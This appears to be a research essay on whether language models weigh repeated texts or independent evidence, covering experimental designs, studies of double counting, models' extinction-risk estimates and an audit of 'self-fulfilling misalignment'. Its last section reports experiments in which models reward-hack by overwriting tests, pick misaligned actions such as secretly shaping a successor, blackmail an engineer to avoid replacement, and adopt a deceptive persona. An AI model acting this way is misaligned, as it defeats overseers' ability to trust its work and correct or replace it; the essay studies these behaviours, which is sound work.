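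### Varying texts and evidence separately

The following design combines features of several recent experiments, none of which ran all of it. Suppose the claim is that tarsite, a made-up mineral, slows rust. The researchers invent studies whose results are three times as probable if the claim is true as if it is false. They write five texts about a single study, and then a hundred texts about that same study. They do this again with five independent studies, dividing the texts among them. After showing the model each set of texts in a new conversation, they ask how likely the claim is. They then fit the answers to the equation

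logit(confidence) = a + b log(number of texts) + g E

The logit of a probability p is the logarithm of its odds, log(p / (1 − p)). E is the log-likelihood ratio of the independent evidence:

E = log [P(results | claim true) / P(results | claim false)]

One study gives E = log 3, or 1.10, and five independent studies give E = 5.49. The fitted number b measures the effect of repetition, and g measures the effect of evidence.

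If a model follows the evidence correctly, b is 0, g is 1, and a is the logarithm of the prior odds. When those odds are even, a is 0, and the model's confidence should be 75% after one study, however many texts repeat it, and about 99.6% after five, as in the earlier example of five studies and a hundred texts.

A model that counts texts as votes has b = 1 and g = 0. When n texts assert a claim and m deny it, the model gives the claim odds of n/m, so the logit is log n − log m. A model that always states the same confidence has b = 0 and g = 0. The table assumes that every condition also includes ten texts that deny the claim and state that they have no evidence.

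| | Follows evidence | Counts texts | Always says 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One study, 5 texts | 75% | 33% | 80% |
| One study, 100 texts | 75% | 91% | 80% |
| Five studies, 5 texts | 99.6% | 33% | 80% |
| Five studies, 100 texts | 99.6% | 91% | 80% |
| b | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| g | 1 | 0 | 0 |

A real model will probably fall in between. With b = 0.2 and g = 0.5, for example, increasing the number of texts from 5 to 100 would raise its confidence slightly more than adding another independent study would.

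The equation won't fit every kind of mistake. If a model treated each text as a new study, its logit would rise in proportion to the number of texts, not the logarithm of that number, so researchers should plot the answers before relying on b. They may also need weaker studies, because models that round their confidence to 99% or 100% leave little room to measure an effect. For example, five studies that each favour the claim by 1.5 to 1 should give a confidence of 88%.

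Starting from even odds also avoids a problem with how models weigh their initial views. Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, found that models gave these views too little weight after seeing someone else's answer. On arithmetic problems, the weight was between 0.20 and 0.65, whereas a Bayesian reasoner would use 1. At even odds, the logarithm of the prior odds is zero, so the weight a model gives it makes no difference.

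### Why the texts must say where their evidence comes from

If ten texts say that tarsite slows rust and none gives a source, a reader can't tell whether the claim rests on ten studies or one. *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models* (2026) states that a reader can always recover the correct grouping of texts by source only if every situation that could have produced the same visible text has the same grouping. When sources aren't stated, it can be reasonable to become more confident as texts accumulate, so a positive b wouldn't show a mistake.

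Each text should therefore identify the study it reports, give the full result, and state how likely that result would be if the claim were true and how likely if it were false. The full result also matters because, without it, repetition can help a reader work out what the study found, as with the two friends who passed on the same weather forecast.

### Whether confidence moves in the right direction

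A less demanding test measures only whether confidence moves in the right direction. Kim and colleagues ran it on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, using science questions, trivia and school mathematics problems. They used the supporting and irrelevant passages described earlier, and added passages rewritten to conflict with the supporting ones, which should lower confidence. The table shows the average stated confidence.

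| Model and questions | No passage | Supporting | Conflicting | Irrelevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, science | 85.1% | 94.3% | 82.7% | 71.4% |
| GPT-3.5, trivia | 82.7% | 92.2% | 79.7% | 69.0% |
| GPT-3.5, mathematics | 74.0% | 99.8% | 93.1% | 76.5% |
| GPT-4o, science | 92.5% | 98.6% | 87.5% | 86.1% |
| GPT-4o, trivia | 91.5% | 93.3% | 86.6% | 87.8% |
| GPT-4o, mathematics | 92.4% | 99.1% | 88.3% | 89.0% |

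Kim and colleagues also measured confidence from word probabilities and from repeated answers. Supporting passages raised both models' confidence on all three kinds of question, by every measure. Only GPT-4o's stated confidence fell significantly after conflicting passages (P = 0.003).

Neither model reliably ignored irrelevant passages. When confidence was measured by repeated answers, the average change was not significant, but confidence fell in five of the six combinations of model and question set and rose in the sixth. Passages from a completely different question set affected the models less, perhaps because they were more obviously irrelevant.

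The test of conflicting evidence is flawed because the models rated their confidence in whatever answer they had just given. On mathematics problems, GPT-3.5's confidence rose from 74.0% to 93.1% after a conflicting passage, while its accuracy fell from 7.8% to 2.3%. The model may have adopted the passage's wrong answer and been more confident in it than in its original answer. Asking about one fixed claim, as in the tarsite design, would avoid this problem.

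Stronger evidence, such as a controlled experiment instead of a casual observation, generally raised stated confidence. But Kim and colleagues didn't calculate how far it should have risen, and they didn't vary the number of texts that reported the same evidence.

### Copies and independent reports in the prompt

Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, calculated the correct confidence. They gave four models 2,976 problems about a hidden yes-or-no fact. Each problem contained six reports, three from each of two sources, and each report had a 65% chance of being right. The prompt stated the prior probability and how closely reports from the same source depended on one another, which ranged from independent reports to copies.

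Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol gave almost exactly the right probability in nearly every problem. Claude Haiku 5.5 gave three copies of one report about as much weight as 2.9 independent reports. On its own, this error would turn a justified confidence of 65% into about 86%. GPT-6 Luna's answers moved from the prior only about 28% as far as the evidence warranted, or roughly a g of 0.28.

The two accurate models could reason before answering, but the researchers had turned reasoning off for the other two, which may explain much of the difference in accuracy. The prompts supplied every number needed for the calculation, so the results don't show that a model would notice shared sources in ordinary articles. Every problem had six reports, so the study measured how models allow for dependence, not b itself.

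The researchers also told the models to count only the earliest report from each source. This improved Haiku's answers when the reports were copies but made them worse when they were independent. Opus and Sol followed the instruction almost perfectly, and their answers also got worse when the reports were independent, because they discarded good evidence. A model could have a b of zero simply because it ignores additional reports, so researchers need to measure g as well.

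In *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026) directly varied how many times a claim was repeated. They showed four older models 80 false claims about invented people, in one or more identical reports from different invented news outlets. The table shows how often each model judged the claims true.

| Model | 1 report | 3 copies | 10 copies | 3 copies, with a note that they share one source |
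|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 6% | 71% | 44% | 74% |
| phi4 14B | 21% | 90% | 50% | 82% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 100% | 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 85% | 0% |

Three copies had a large effect on the two smaller models, even with the note. Ten copies had less effect than three, which a single value of b couldn't describe. A model that counts sources would treat three copies of one story as one report, but Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 64% of the claims after one report and none after three copies with the note. It also rejected true claims about invented people, so it seems to have taken the note as a warning. A statement about sources can therefore change confidence by itself, so the tarsite texts would need similar wording in every condition.

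Metales and colleagues recorded whether models accepted a claim, not how confident they were. They also compared copied reports with differently worded ones, but different wording doesn't make reports independent.

*What Counts as Evidence?* (Zhang, Jiang and Lu, 2026) tested how 13 models chose between conflicting accounts, varying, among other things, whether the reports rested on independent evidence. That change shifted GPT-5.4's choices by 70 percentage points and Claude Opus 4.7's by 55, but GPT-6 Sol's by less than one. GPT-6 Sol always chose the source with the better record. Most of these choices had no single correct answer, so a small shift isn't necessarily an error.

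In the same study, Qwen3.8-27B identified the source with the better record 99.5% of the time when asked, but swapping the two sources' records had no effect on its choices. This is why researchers should measure changes in a model's answers instead of asking it what it noticed.

*Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026) shows how to vary the evidence while holding the number of texts fixed. It kept the number of reports at 16 and increased the number of independent sources behind them from 1 to 16. However, it tested formulas for combining estimates, not language models.

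### Running the test during training

A model might handle copies well in a prompt but still be swayed by repetition in its training text. Researchers could test this by adding the tarsite texts to the pretraining data. Training a separate model for each condition would be expensive, but in *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) ran ten experiments in a single training run. They trained a model with about 1.5 billion parameters on 210 billion tokens and altered 1.8% of the text, with little effect on the model's general performance. In one experiment, they added benchmark questions with their answers. Four repetitions raised the model's score on those questions by about one percentage point, and 144 raised it by 19 points.

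A run like this could include many invented claims, each with a different number of texts and studies. Bordt and Pawelczyk also developed a way to check beforehand whether experiments in the same run would interfere with each other.

Repetition made little difference in a small fine-tuning test by Metales and colleagues. A model trained on every copy of a false claim learned 86% of the claims about invented people, compared with 83% for a model that accepted each claim only once. But the procedure replayed accepted claims from a buffer, so the second model could also see a claim many times. The test measured whether the models learned the claims, not how confident they were in them.

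A training test would also have to check whether the model learned where the evidence came from. In the Negation Neglect experiments, models learned claims but not the warnings attached to them, and they could fail to learn statements about sources in the same way. The researchers should therefore ask the trained model how many studies there were. If it can't answer correctly, a positive b may mean that it didn't learn that the texts shared a source.

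### Counting claims in real training text

For real claims, researchers need to know how often a view appears in the training text. *Infini-gram* is a search engine that counts exact strings of words in collections of trillions of tokens. It lists every position in the text, sorted alphabetically by the passage that starts there, so all passages that begin with "Homer wrote the Odyssey" are next to each other. The program finds the first and last of these, much like looking up a word in a dictionary, and calculates the count from their positions in the list.

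*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) uses this index to connect a model's answers to its training data. It finds the longest stretches of an answer that appear word for word in the data, keeps those made up of the least common words, and retrieves up to ten documents for each. For one OLMo 2 model, it searches 3.2 billion documents containing 4.6 trillion tokens in about 4.5 seconds per answer. Liu and colleagues warn that a matching document didn't necessarily cause the answer and shouldn't count as evidence for it.

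Exact matching finds words, not claims. A search for "Homer wrote the Odyssey" would count all of these sentences as support:

- "It is a mistake to think that Homer wrote the Odyssey."
- "My teacher told us that Homer wrote the Odyssey."
- "What if Homer wrote the Odyssey but not the Iliad?"

It would miss "the Odyssey, Homer's second epic", which assumes that he wrote both poems.

Even small changes in wording can make a copy hard to detect. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) found that renaming variables in code often stopped OLMoTrace from ranking the true source first. Software that looks for similar text, not just exact matches, also has trouble with heavier rewriting. In tests by Metales and colleagues, such a program matched 92% of lightly edited news articles to their originals but none of the 600 versions that three language models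 had reworded.

A better program compared the names, numbers and quotations in two articles. It recognized 91% of one model's rewrites, but only 17% of pairs in which two news outlets had used the same source, because journalists usually add their own details.

A more reliable count would start with several differently worded searches. People or a language model could then label a random sample of the results, recording whether each text asserts, denies or merely quotes the view and where its evidence comes from. The count would still miss texts that none of the searches found. Estimating E would be harder, because someone would have to judge the strength of the evidence on a question that experts dispute.

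### Models trained only on old text

Another test uses real disputes from the past. Researchers train a model only on text written before a certain year, then check whether it favours a view that was in the minority then but that later evidence confirmed. For example, most geologists in 1930 rejected the idea that continents move. If a model trained only on text from before 1931 favoured the idea, it wouldn't simply be repeating the majority view.

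Asking a current model to answer as if it were 1930 isn't a good substitute, because its training text already includes how the dispute ended. In *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026), a 20-billion-parameter model had to pick which of two rival explanations truly reinterpreted earlier ideas. The test used three historical episodes, including Einstein's relativity against Lorentz's aether theory, and two invented ones. The model was right 87% of the time with the real names and 48% when the researchers replaced them, about what it would score by guessing (50%). It appears to have recalled the famous cases instead of evaluating the explanations.

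Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (*Introducing talkie*, 2026) trained a 13-billion-parameter model on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. They tested it on descriptions of nearly 5,000 historical events, and it assigned lower probabilities to descriptions of events after 1930, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s. This shows that the training cutoff limited the information available to the model, but it doesn't show how evidence affected the model's confidence. Levine and colleagues suggest testing whether such models can arrive at later discoveries, but they report no results.

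Some later information also got into talkie's training data, probably through misdated documents and modern introductions to old books. The model can give some details of the Second World War and the United Nations, although The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks* reports that its answers express doubt that a second world war will happen. Even a few modern sentences about drifting continents could spoil the test. The researchers also used current Claude models in post-training, which could introduce modern assumptions.

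If talkie rejected a correct minority view, this might only mean that it reasons poorly. It scored below an otherwise identical model trained on modern web text, even after the researchers removed questions that someone in 1930 couldn't have answered. Errors in the scanned text probably contributed to the lower score.

Another model, GPT-1900, was first trained on text written before 1900. Its developer then trained it to reason about observations that contradict the physics of that time, such as the photoelectric effect. *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6* reports a score of 0.58 for one version on the developer's physics test. Because of the extra training, the score doesn't show what the model would have concluded from the old texts alone.

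The evidence for a view that turned out to be true may have been weak at the time. In 1930 the case for continental drift included matching coastlines and fossils, but nobody had a convincing account of what moved the continents. A model that gives the idea a 30% probability on the evidence available in 1930 could be weighing that evidence well.

Testing models only on minority views that famously proved correct would favor contrarian models, much as choosing questions that models had failed distorted the results of polling. Suppose there were 100 minority views in 1930 and 10 of them proved correct. One model gives every minority view a 90% chance of being correct, and another gives each 10%. The table shows their Brier scores, where lower is better.

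| Views tested | Model that says 90% | Model that says 10% |
|---|---|---|
| The 10 vindicated views | 0.01 | 0.81 |
| All 100 views | 0.73 | 0.09 |

For a fair test, researchers would list past disputes from sources written at the time, before checking how the disputes ended, and include those in which the majority was right. They would also need to count the texts on each side and include some disputes in which the evidence available at the time clearly favoured the less common view.

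Another way to avoid choosing famous cases is to check models' predictions against later research. *Generating Literature-Driven Scientific Theories at Scale* (2026) had models propose theories using knowledge up to June 2025, then checked their predictions against papers from the next six months. When the models aimed for novelty and could consult earlier papers, later results supported 61% of the predictions that could be checked. But only 16% of the proposed laws had any relevant new papers, so a test of minority views would probably have to wait longer than six months.

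## Disputed claims about AI risk and alignment

Claims about the dangers of advanced AI are hard to judge by any of the methods described so far, because few have a settled answer to score against. Their support ranges from philosophical arguments to a handful of experiments, mostly on models much weaker than the systems people worry about. Much of the writing also comes from small communities whose members cite one another.

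Writers also repeat figures from other texts. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) lists nine well-known estimates of the probability that AI will cause human extinction or something comparable. They range from below 0.01% (the AI researcher Yann LeCun) to above 95% (the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky), and all nine come from one page on the website of PauseAI, a campaign group. Training data that included both the paper and the page would contain each estimate twice, although each person gave it once.

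"The consensus" could mean at least three things here. General text includes many novels, films and news stories in which AI turns against people, though a film plot isn't a claim that real AI will do so. Machine-learning researchers mostly give extinction a low but not negligible probability. Alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, tend to be more worried. A model that learned mainly from general text wouldn't necessarily reflect the views of either group of researchers.

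### Whose heads to count

Disagreement among experts is partly related to how well they know the arguments. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people with research or professional experience in AI and found two clusters of beliefs. People in one cluster saw AI as a controllable tool, and tended to think that future AIs will have no goals of their own, that people can always switch off an AI that behaves badly, and that catastrophic risks are overstated. People in the other saw advanced AI as a possibly uncontrollable agent that would develop a drive to preserve itself. Both views are coherent, so a language model's training wouldn't favour either for its consistency alone.

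Of those surveyed, 63% had never heard of *instrumental convergence* or knew only the name. It is the idea that systems with very different goals would pursue the same subgoals, such as staying switched on, because these help with almost any goal. People who knew the idea better were less likely to call catastrophic risks overstated, but the correlation was only −0.23, so familiarity accounted for about 5% of the variation in that answer. The difference was larger for *scalable oversight*, a term for methods of supervising AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors. Among people familiar with it, 15% agreed that we can always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the rest.

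Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it. The cause could also run the other way, since people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about it. Field had each participant read one of four short texts, three of them warnings about technology, and their views hardly changed. That counts somewhat against the unfamiliarity explanation, although reading one short text can't replace knowing the research.

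The table shows average agreement with four of Field's statements, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Human-level AI is too far away to worry about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
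| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

Agreement that the risks are overstated averaged 3.13 across all respondents, slightly on the "agree" side of neutral. If the three groups counted equally, the average would be 2.80, on the "disagree" side. Whether experts appear to agree on average therefore depends on how many respondents came from each group, and two thirds of Field's sample were academics.

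The figures for safety researchers are also fragile. Most of these researchers came from one fellowship programme. Probably only seven of them answered these questions, since their averages are all multiples of one seventh. About 10% of the people Field emailed took part, and people interested in AI safety may have been more willing to reply.

### Ten per cent from 241 models

Language models' estimates of existential risk from AI vary much less than researchers' estimates do. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) used a question from a 2023 survey of AI researchers to ask 241 models from 33 developers for the probability that future AI advances will cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The models had no web access. Each gave a probability, a 90% confidence interval for it,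 the most likely cause and a short explanation. Kauk asked every model five times at each reasoning setting it offered, then averaged the five answers.

| | 241 models | 1,321 researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 10.0% | 5% |
| Mean | 10.2% | 16.2% |
| Middle 90% of answers | 3.5% to 15.8% | 0% to 70% |
| Standard deviation | 4.6 points | 23.0 points |

The comparison slightly exaggerates the difference in spread, because each researcher answered once while each model's figure averages five answers. Kauk's reliability figures imply that single answers from the models would have a standard deviation of about 5.8 points, so the researchers' answers would vary about four times as much as the models', rather than five times.

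Differences between groups of models were small. Chinese developers' models gave somewhat higher estimates than American ones, enough to turn 10% into about 12%. The evidence for this difference is weak, since a joint test of all the regions was not significant (P = 0.069). More expensive models, which tend to be more capable, also gave higher estimates. A typical model priced at $0.03 per million input tokens would give an estimate of 7.0%, and one priced at $16 would give 13.2%. Newer models agreed with each other more closely than older ones did, but their estimates weren't higher.

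The amount of reasoning barely affected the estimate, but the upper end of the range around it was 2.7 points higher at maximum reasoning than at medium. At default settings, 88% of the models' answers gave loss of control over AI as the most likely cause.

Kauk doesn't treat the answers as independent judgments, because the models probably repeat much of the same training text. There are at least three possible explanations for the agreement.

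### Copied, reasoned or moderated?

The models may be repeating figures that people often quote, since a risk of about 10% is easy to find in text. For example, Field reports that roughly 40% of researchers in the 2023 survey gave catastrophic outcomes more than a 10% chance. Growiec and Prettner cite the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate that AI contributes about 10 percentage points to the risk of extinction by 2100. But 10% is neither the median nor the mean of the survey whose question Kauk used, so the models weren't just repeating that survey's result.

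Kauk found that 18% of the models' explanations contained a word such as "survey", "expert" or "researcher". This doesn't measure how many models copied a figure, because a model can repeat one without mentioning its source, or mention experts after reaching a figure some other way.

A second possibility is that the models evaluate the arguments. If so, we might expect longer reasoning to change their estimates, but on average it didn't. This is only weak evidence against the possibility, because individual changes could cancel out, or a model could have absorbed the arguments during training. The higher estimates from expensive models are also ambiguous. These models may be better at evaluating arguments, retain more of what people have published, or have had different post-training.

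A stricter test would ask models for the parts of the estimate as well as the total. Growiec and Prettner divide the risk into four probabilities:

p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

p₁ is the probability that AI able to do all economically valuable work arrives, and p₂ is the probability that it then takes over the important decisions. p₃ is the probability that its goals conflict with human flourishing at that point. If they don't, p₄ is the probability that they come to conflict later and nobody can correct them. The total probability of such a conflict is 19% if all four are 50%, and 20% if p₁ is 100%, p₂ and p₃ are 30% and p₄ is 50%. Two people can therefore nearly agree on the total while disagreeing about p₁, p₂ and p₃.

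Kauk asked only for the total, but researchers could also ask a model for each part in a separate conversation and check whether the parts combine to give the total it states. They should roughly agree if the model derived its total from the arguments, but would agree only by luck if it recalled a popular figure.

Post-training may also have taught models to give moderate answers, and developers' published rules do not rule this out. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models calls for uncertainty that matches the evidence and reasoning, and for balanced information on genuinely contested questions. It also rejects false balance, permits disagreement with experts and directs Claude to say plainly what clear evidence shows. The first version of OpenAI's equivalent, the Model Spec, published in May 2024, directed the assistant to describe significant views, especially those that reliable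 sources support, and to represent their level of support accurately. "Support" could mean evidence or the number of supporters, and on AI risk these may favor different answers.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic trained models on documents about the constitution. After this training, models reported different beliefs depending on whether they were asked "what does Claude think" or "what do you think". The gap persisted even in Claude Opus 4.5. Kauk used only one wording, so a different one might have produced different estimates.

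Models can learn set phrases from post-training. *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) reports that the words "as an AI language model" never occur in the Pile, a pretraining collection of 383 billion tokens. They occur about 2,700 times per billion tokens in a set of example conversations for post-training. But nobody has shown that models learned the figure of 10% in the same way.

Kauk's data can't distinguish between the three explanations, but they make it very unlikely that 241 models analysed the question independently and happened to agree. Kauk suggests testing whether the estimates persist when developers leave published estimates out of the training text. Researchers could also ask the same models about other risks, such as a supervolcano or an engineered pandemic. If the answers were all near 10%, a general tendency to give moderate answers would be the best explanation. The test that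 varies the number of texts and the amount of evidence separately could then measure how much new arguments and repeated figures each change the estimate.

### An audit: does text about misbehaving AI make models misbehave?

Some claims about AI risk are easier to investigate than extinction. One is that stories, articles and research papers about AI systems that deceive people or seize power teach models to act the same way. Researchers call this *self-fulfilling misalignment*. These are some of the texts that assert the claim or pass it on as a serious concern:

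- A forum post, *Consider keeping your threat models private*, warned that publishing descriptions of AI threats may make those threats more likely. It relied on one experiment at Anthropic.
- The Google DeepMind researcher Alex Turner argued for the claim in March 2025, writing as TurnTrout (2025), in *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI models*.
- Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) repeated it a month later, citing Turner and the same Anthropic experiment.
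- Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, asserted it on the basis of their own experiment.
- *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) described it as a particular concern, citing other people's work.
- Kutasov and colleagues wrote in May 2026 that Claude had "most likely learned" its expectations about how AIs behave from science fiction.
- Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act "evil"* (2026) reported this a few days later.

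These seven texts rest mainly on three sets of experiments, two of them from Anthropic teams that share some members. The other five texts report no experiments of their own on the claim, so they draw attention to it but add little evidence.

The forum post and the DeepMind paper cite an experiment by Hu, Wright and colleagues, reported in *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*. *Reward hacking* means scoring well on a task in a way that defeats its purpose, such as rewriting the test that a program has to pass. The researchers generated one set of documents that described Claude as often doing this and another that described it as never doing so. The documents discussed the behaviour without demonstrating it.

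In the largest model, the first set of documents raised reward hacking from 4.7% to 9.1% of responses, and the second lowered it to 3.5%. Both sets used words about reward hacking about equally often, so the difference probably came from what the documents claimed about Claude. The second-largest model showed no increase, and the researchers don't know why. Realistic post-training removed nearly all of the increase in the worst behaviours, which were deception and overwriting tests, and left only slight increases in ordinary reward hacking. Hu and colleagues called the work preliminary and said they used an unusually large volume of documents.

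Tice and colleagues trained four models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters. They tested the models on questions that each described a short scenario with two possible actions, one acceptable and one misaligned, such as secretly making a successor loyal to the AI's own goals. They generated thousands of documents about AIs in similar scenarios for each of the 2,671 "article" questions and none for the "textbook" questions. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action before post-training.

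| Training text | Article questions | Textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Ordinary text plus about 1% on misaligned AI | 51% | 40% |
| Most AI-related text removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary text plus about 1% on well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

The clearest result is that text about well-behaved AI helps. Text about misaligned AI had a small effect on the scenarios it described and none on the others. Each row comes from a single training run, so chance differences between runs could explain the rise from 45% to 51%.

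The filtered model is more relevant to the claim about existing text, and its lower rates support that claim. But the filter removed 9.3% of the pretraining data, which covered AI discussion in general as well as stories about evil machines. The model may have chosen differently because it had learned less about AI.

After post-training, the model that had read extra documents about misaligned AI chose the misaligned action less often than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier to remove in post-training. When they added such documents only near the end of pretraining, an increase in misaligned choices remained after post-training.

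OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) provides contrary evidence. The researchers used 230,000 of Tice and colleagues' documents to train copies of an existing model about the size of o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model. One copy was trained on documents about misaligned AI, another on documents about well-behaved AI, and a third on neither. All three then received the same reasoning training, with no safety training that could have hidden a difference.

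On Tice and colleagues' own questions, the three models ranked as expected, but the gaps were smaller. The ranking mostly disappeared in more realistic tests. In conversations, the two models trained on documents about AI usually scored about the same as each other, and neither ever scored worse than the third. On one benchmark, the model trained on documents about misaligned AI behaved better than the one trained on documents about well-behaved AI. In tests where models carried out tasks, the three models' averages didn't differ significantly.

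This weakens the claim that more stories about bad AI make finished models worse. But all three models had already learned from ordinary internet text, so it doesn't show that removing the existing stories would have no effect. It also reused the same documents, so it isn't a fully independent check.

Anthropic's evidence about science fiction is indirect. Kutasov and colleagues lowered a model's blackmail rate from 65% to 19% by training it on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AIs. The rate came from a test where an AI could avoid replacement by blackmailing an engineer. They also found that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in a test scenario had a different name, which fits their view that the model fell back on expectations from pretraining. But good stories could help even if bad ones didn't cause the problem, and the researchers didn't report training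 a model without the bad ones.

According to the report Anthropic published with Claude 4, quoted in Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem*, the model sometimes took on the persona of a deceptive AI from Anthropic's earlier research during training, probably because it had learned from published transcripts. Anthropic then trained this behaviour away. Every Claude model since October 2025 has also scored zero on the blackmail evaluation, according to The Next Web (2026).

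The AI Futures Project argues in *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy* that the effect usually needs very prominent text and little later training. It calls anything it writes "a drop in the ocean" of training data. The group has an interest in this conclusion because it publishes scenarios in which AI goes wrong, but Hu and colleagues' post-training results and OpenAI's experiment both support it.

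### From the evidence to a number

The texts in this dispute conflate two claims that deserve different levels of confidence. The narrow claim is that training a model on a high concentration of documents about misbehaving AI can make it misbehave more in closely related tests. Results from Hu and colleagues, Tice and colleagues, and OpenAI all support this claim, with some exceptions, so confidence above 90% seems reasonable.

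The broad claim is that existing text about misbehaving AI makes finished assistants noticeably more likely to misbehave in realistic tasks. The table shows one way to weigh the evidence for this claim, using odds as in the earlier example of the five studies. The numbers are judgments rather than measurements.

| Evidence | Odds for the broad claim |
|---|---|
| The model without most AI-related text misbehaved less | 2 to 1 |
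| Good stories reduced blackmail, and Claude 4 imitated published transcripts | 1.5 to 1 |
| Post-training removed or reversed most of the effect | 1 to 1.5 |
| OpenAI found no clear effect in realistic tests | 1 to 3 |

Starting from even odds, these odds multiply to 2 to 3, or 40%. If OpenAI's result should count for only 1 to 2, because its models had already been trained on the existing stories, the figure would be 50%. Multiplying assumes the four pieces of evidence are independent, which isn't entirely true.

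Counting texts would give a different answer, 78%, because seven of the texts above assert or repeat the claim, while OpenAI's report and the AI Futures Project's article count against it. These nine texts aren't a representative sample of any model's training data, but 78% is too high for the broad claim and too low for the narrow one, because the count doesn't distinguish between them.

### What to report beside the number

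If a research assistant answers only "40%", the reader cannot tell whether the figure reflects the view's popularity or the evidence for it. The assistant should first make clear that 40% applies to the broad claim, then say who holds that view. Researchers at Anthropic and Google DeepMind take the claim seriously, but the AI Futures Project doubts it. Turner, who helped popularize it, told Transformer that it is still "pretty hypothetical".

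The assistant should also say which evidence is independent. Here, three sets of experiments support some version of the claim, and one contrary experiment uses the same documents as one of those sets.

Finally, it should specify what evidence would change the estimate. The most useful result would come from training several models with and without the existing text about misbehaving AI, giving them all full post-training, and comparing them on realistic tasks. Suppose a clear difference is five times as likely if the broad claim is true as if it is false. Finding one would then raise the estimate from 40% to about 77%. If finding no difference is five times as likely when the claim is false as when it is true, that result would lower the estimate from 40% to about 12%.

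The same details would improve an answer about extinction. Rather than just giving 10%, an assistant could report that the surveyed researchers' median estimate was 5% and their mean was 16%, that the few safety researchers in Field's survey were more worried than other experts, and that agreement among models adds little evidence. It could also explain how the audit's results would affect the estimate. If models blackmail people in tests because they imitate fiction, those tests are weaker evidence that capable AI systems will seek power regardless of their training data. If models trained without such stories still behaved this way, the case for instrumental convergence would be stronger, and the estimate should rise.
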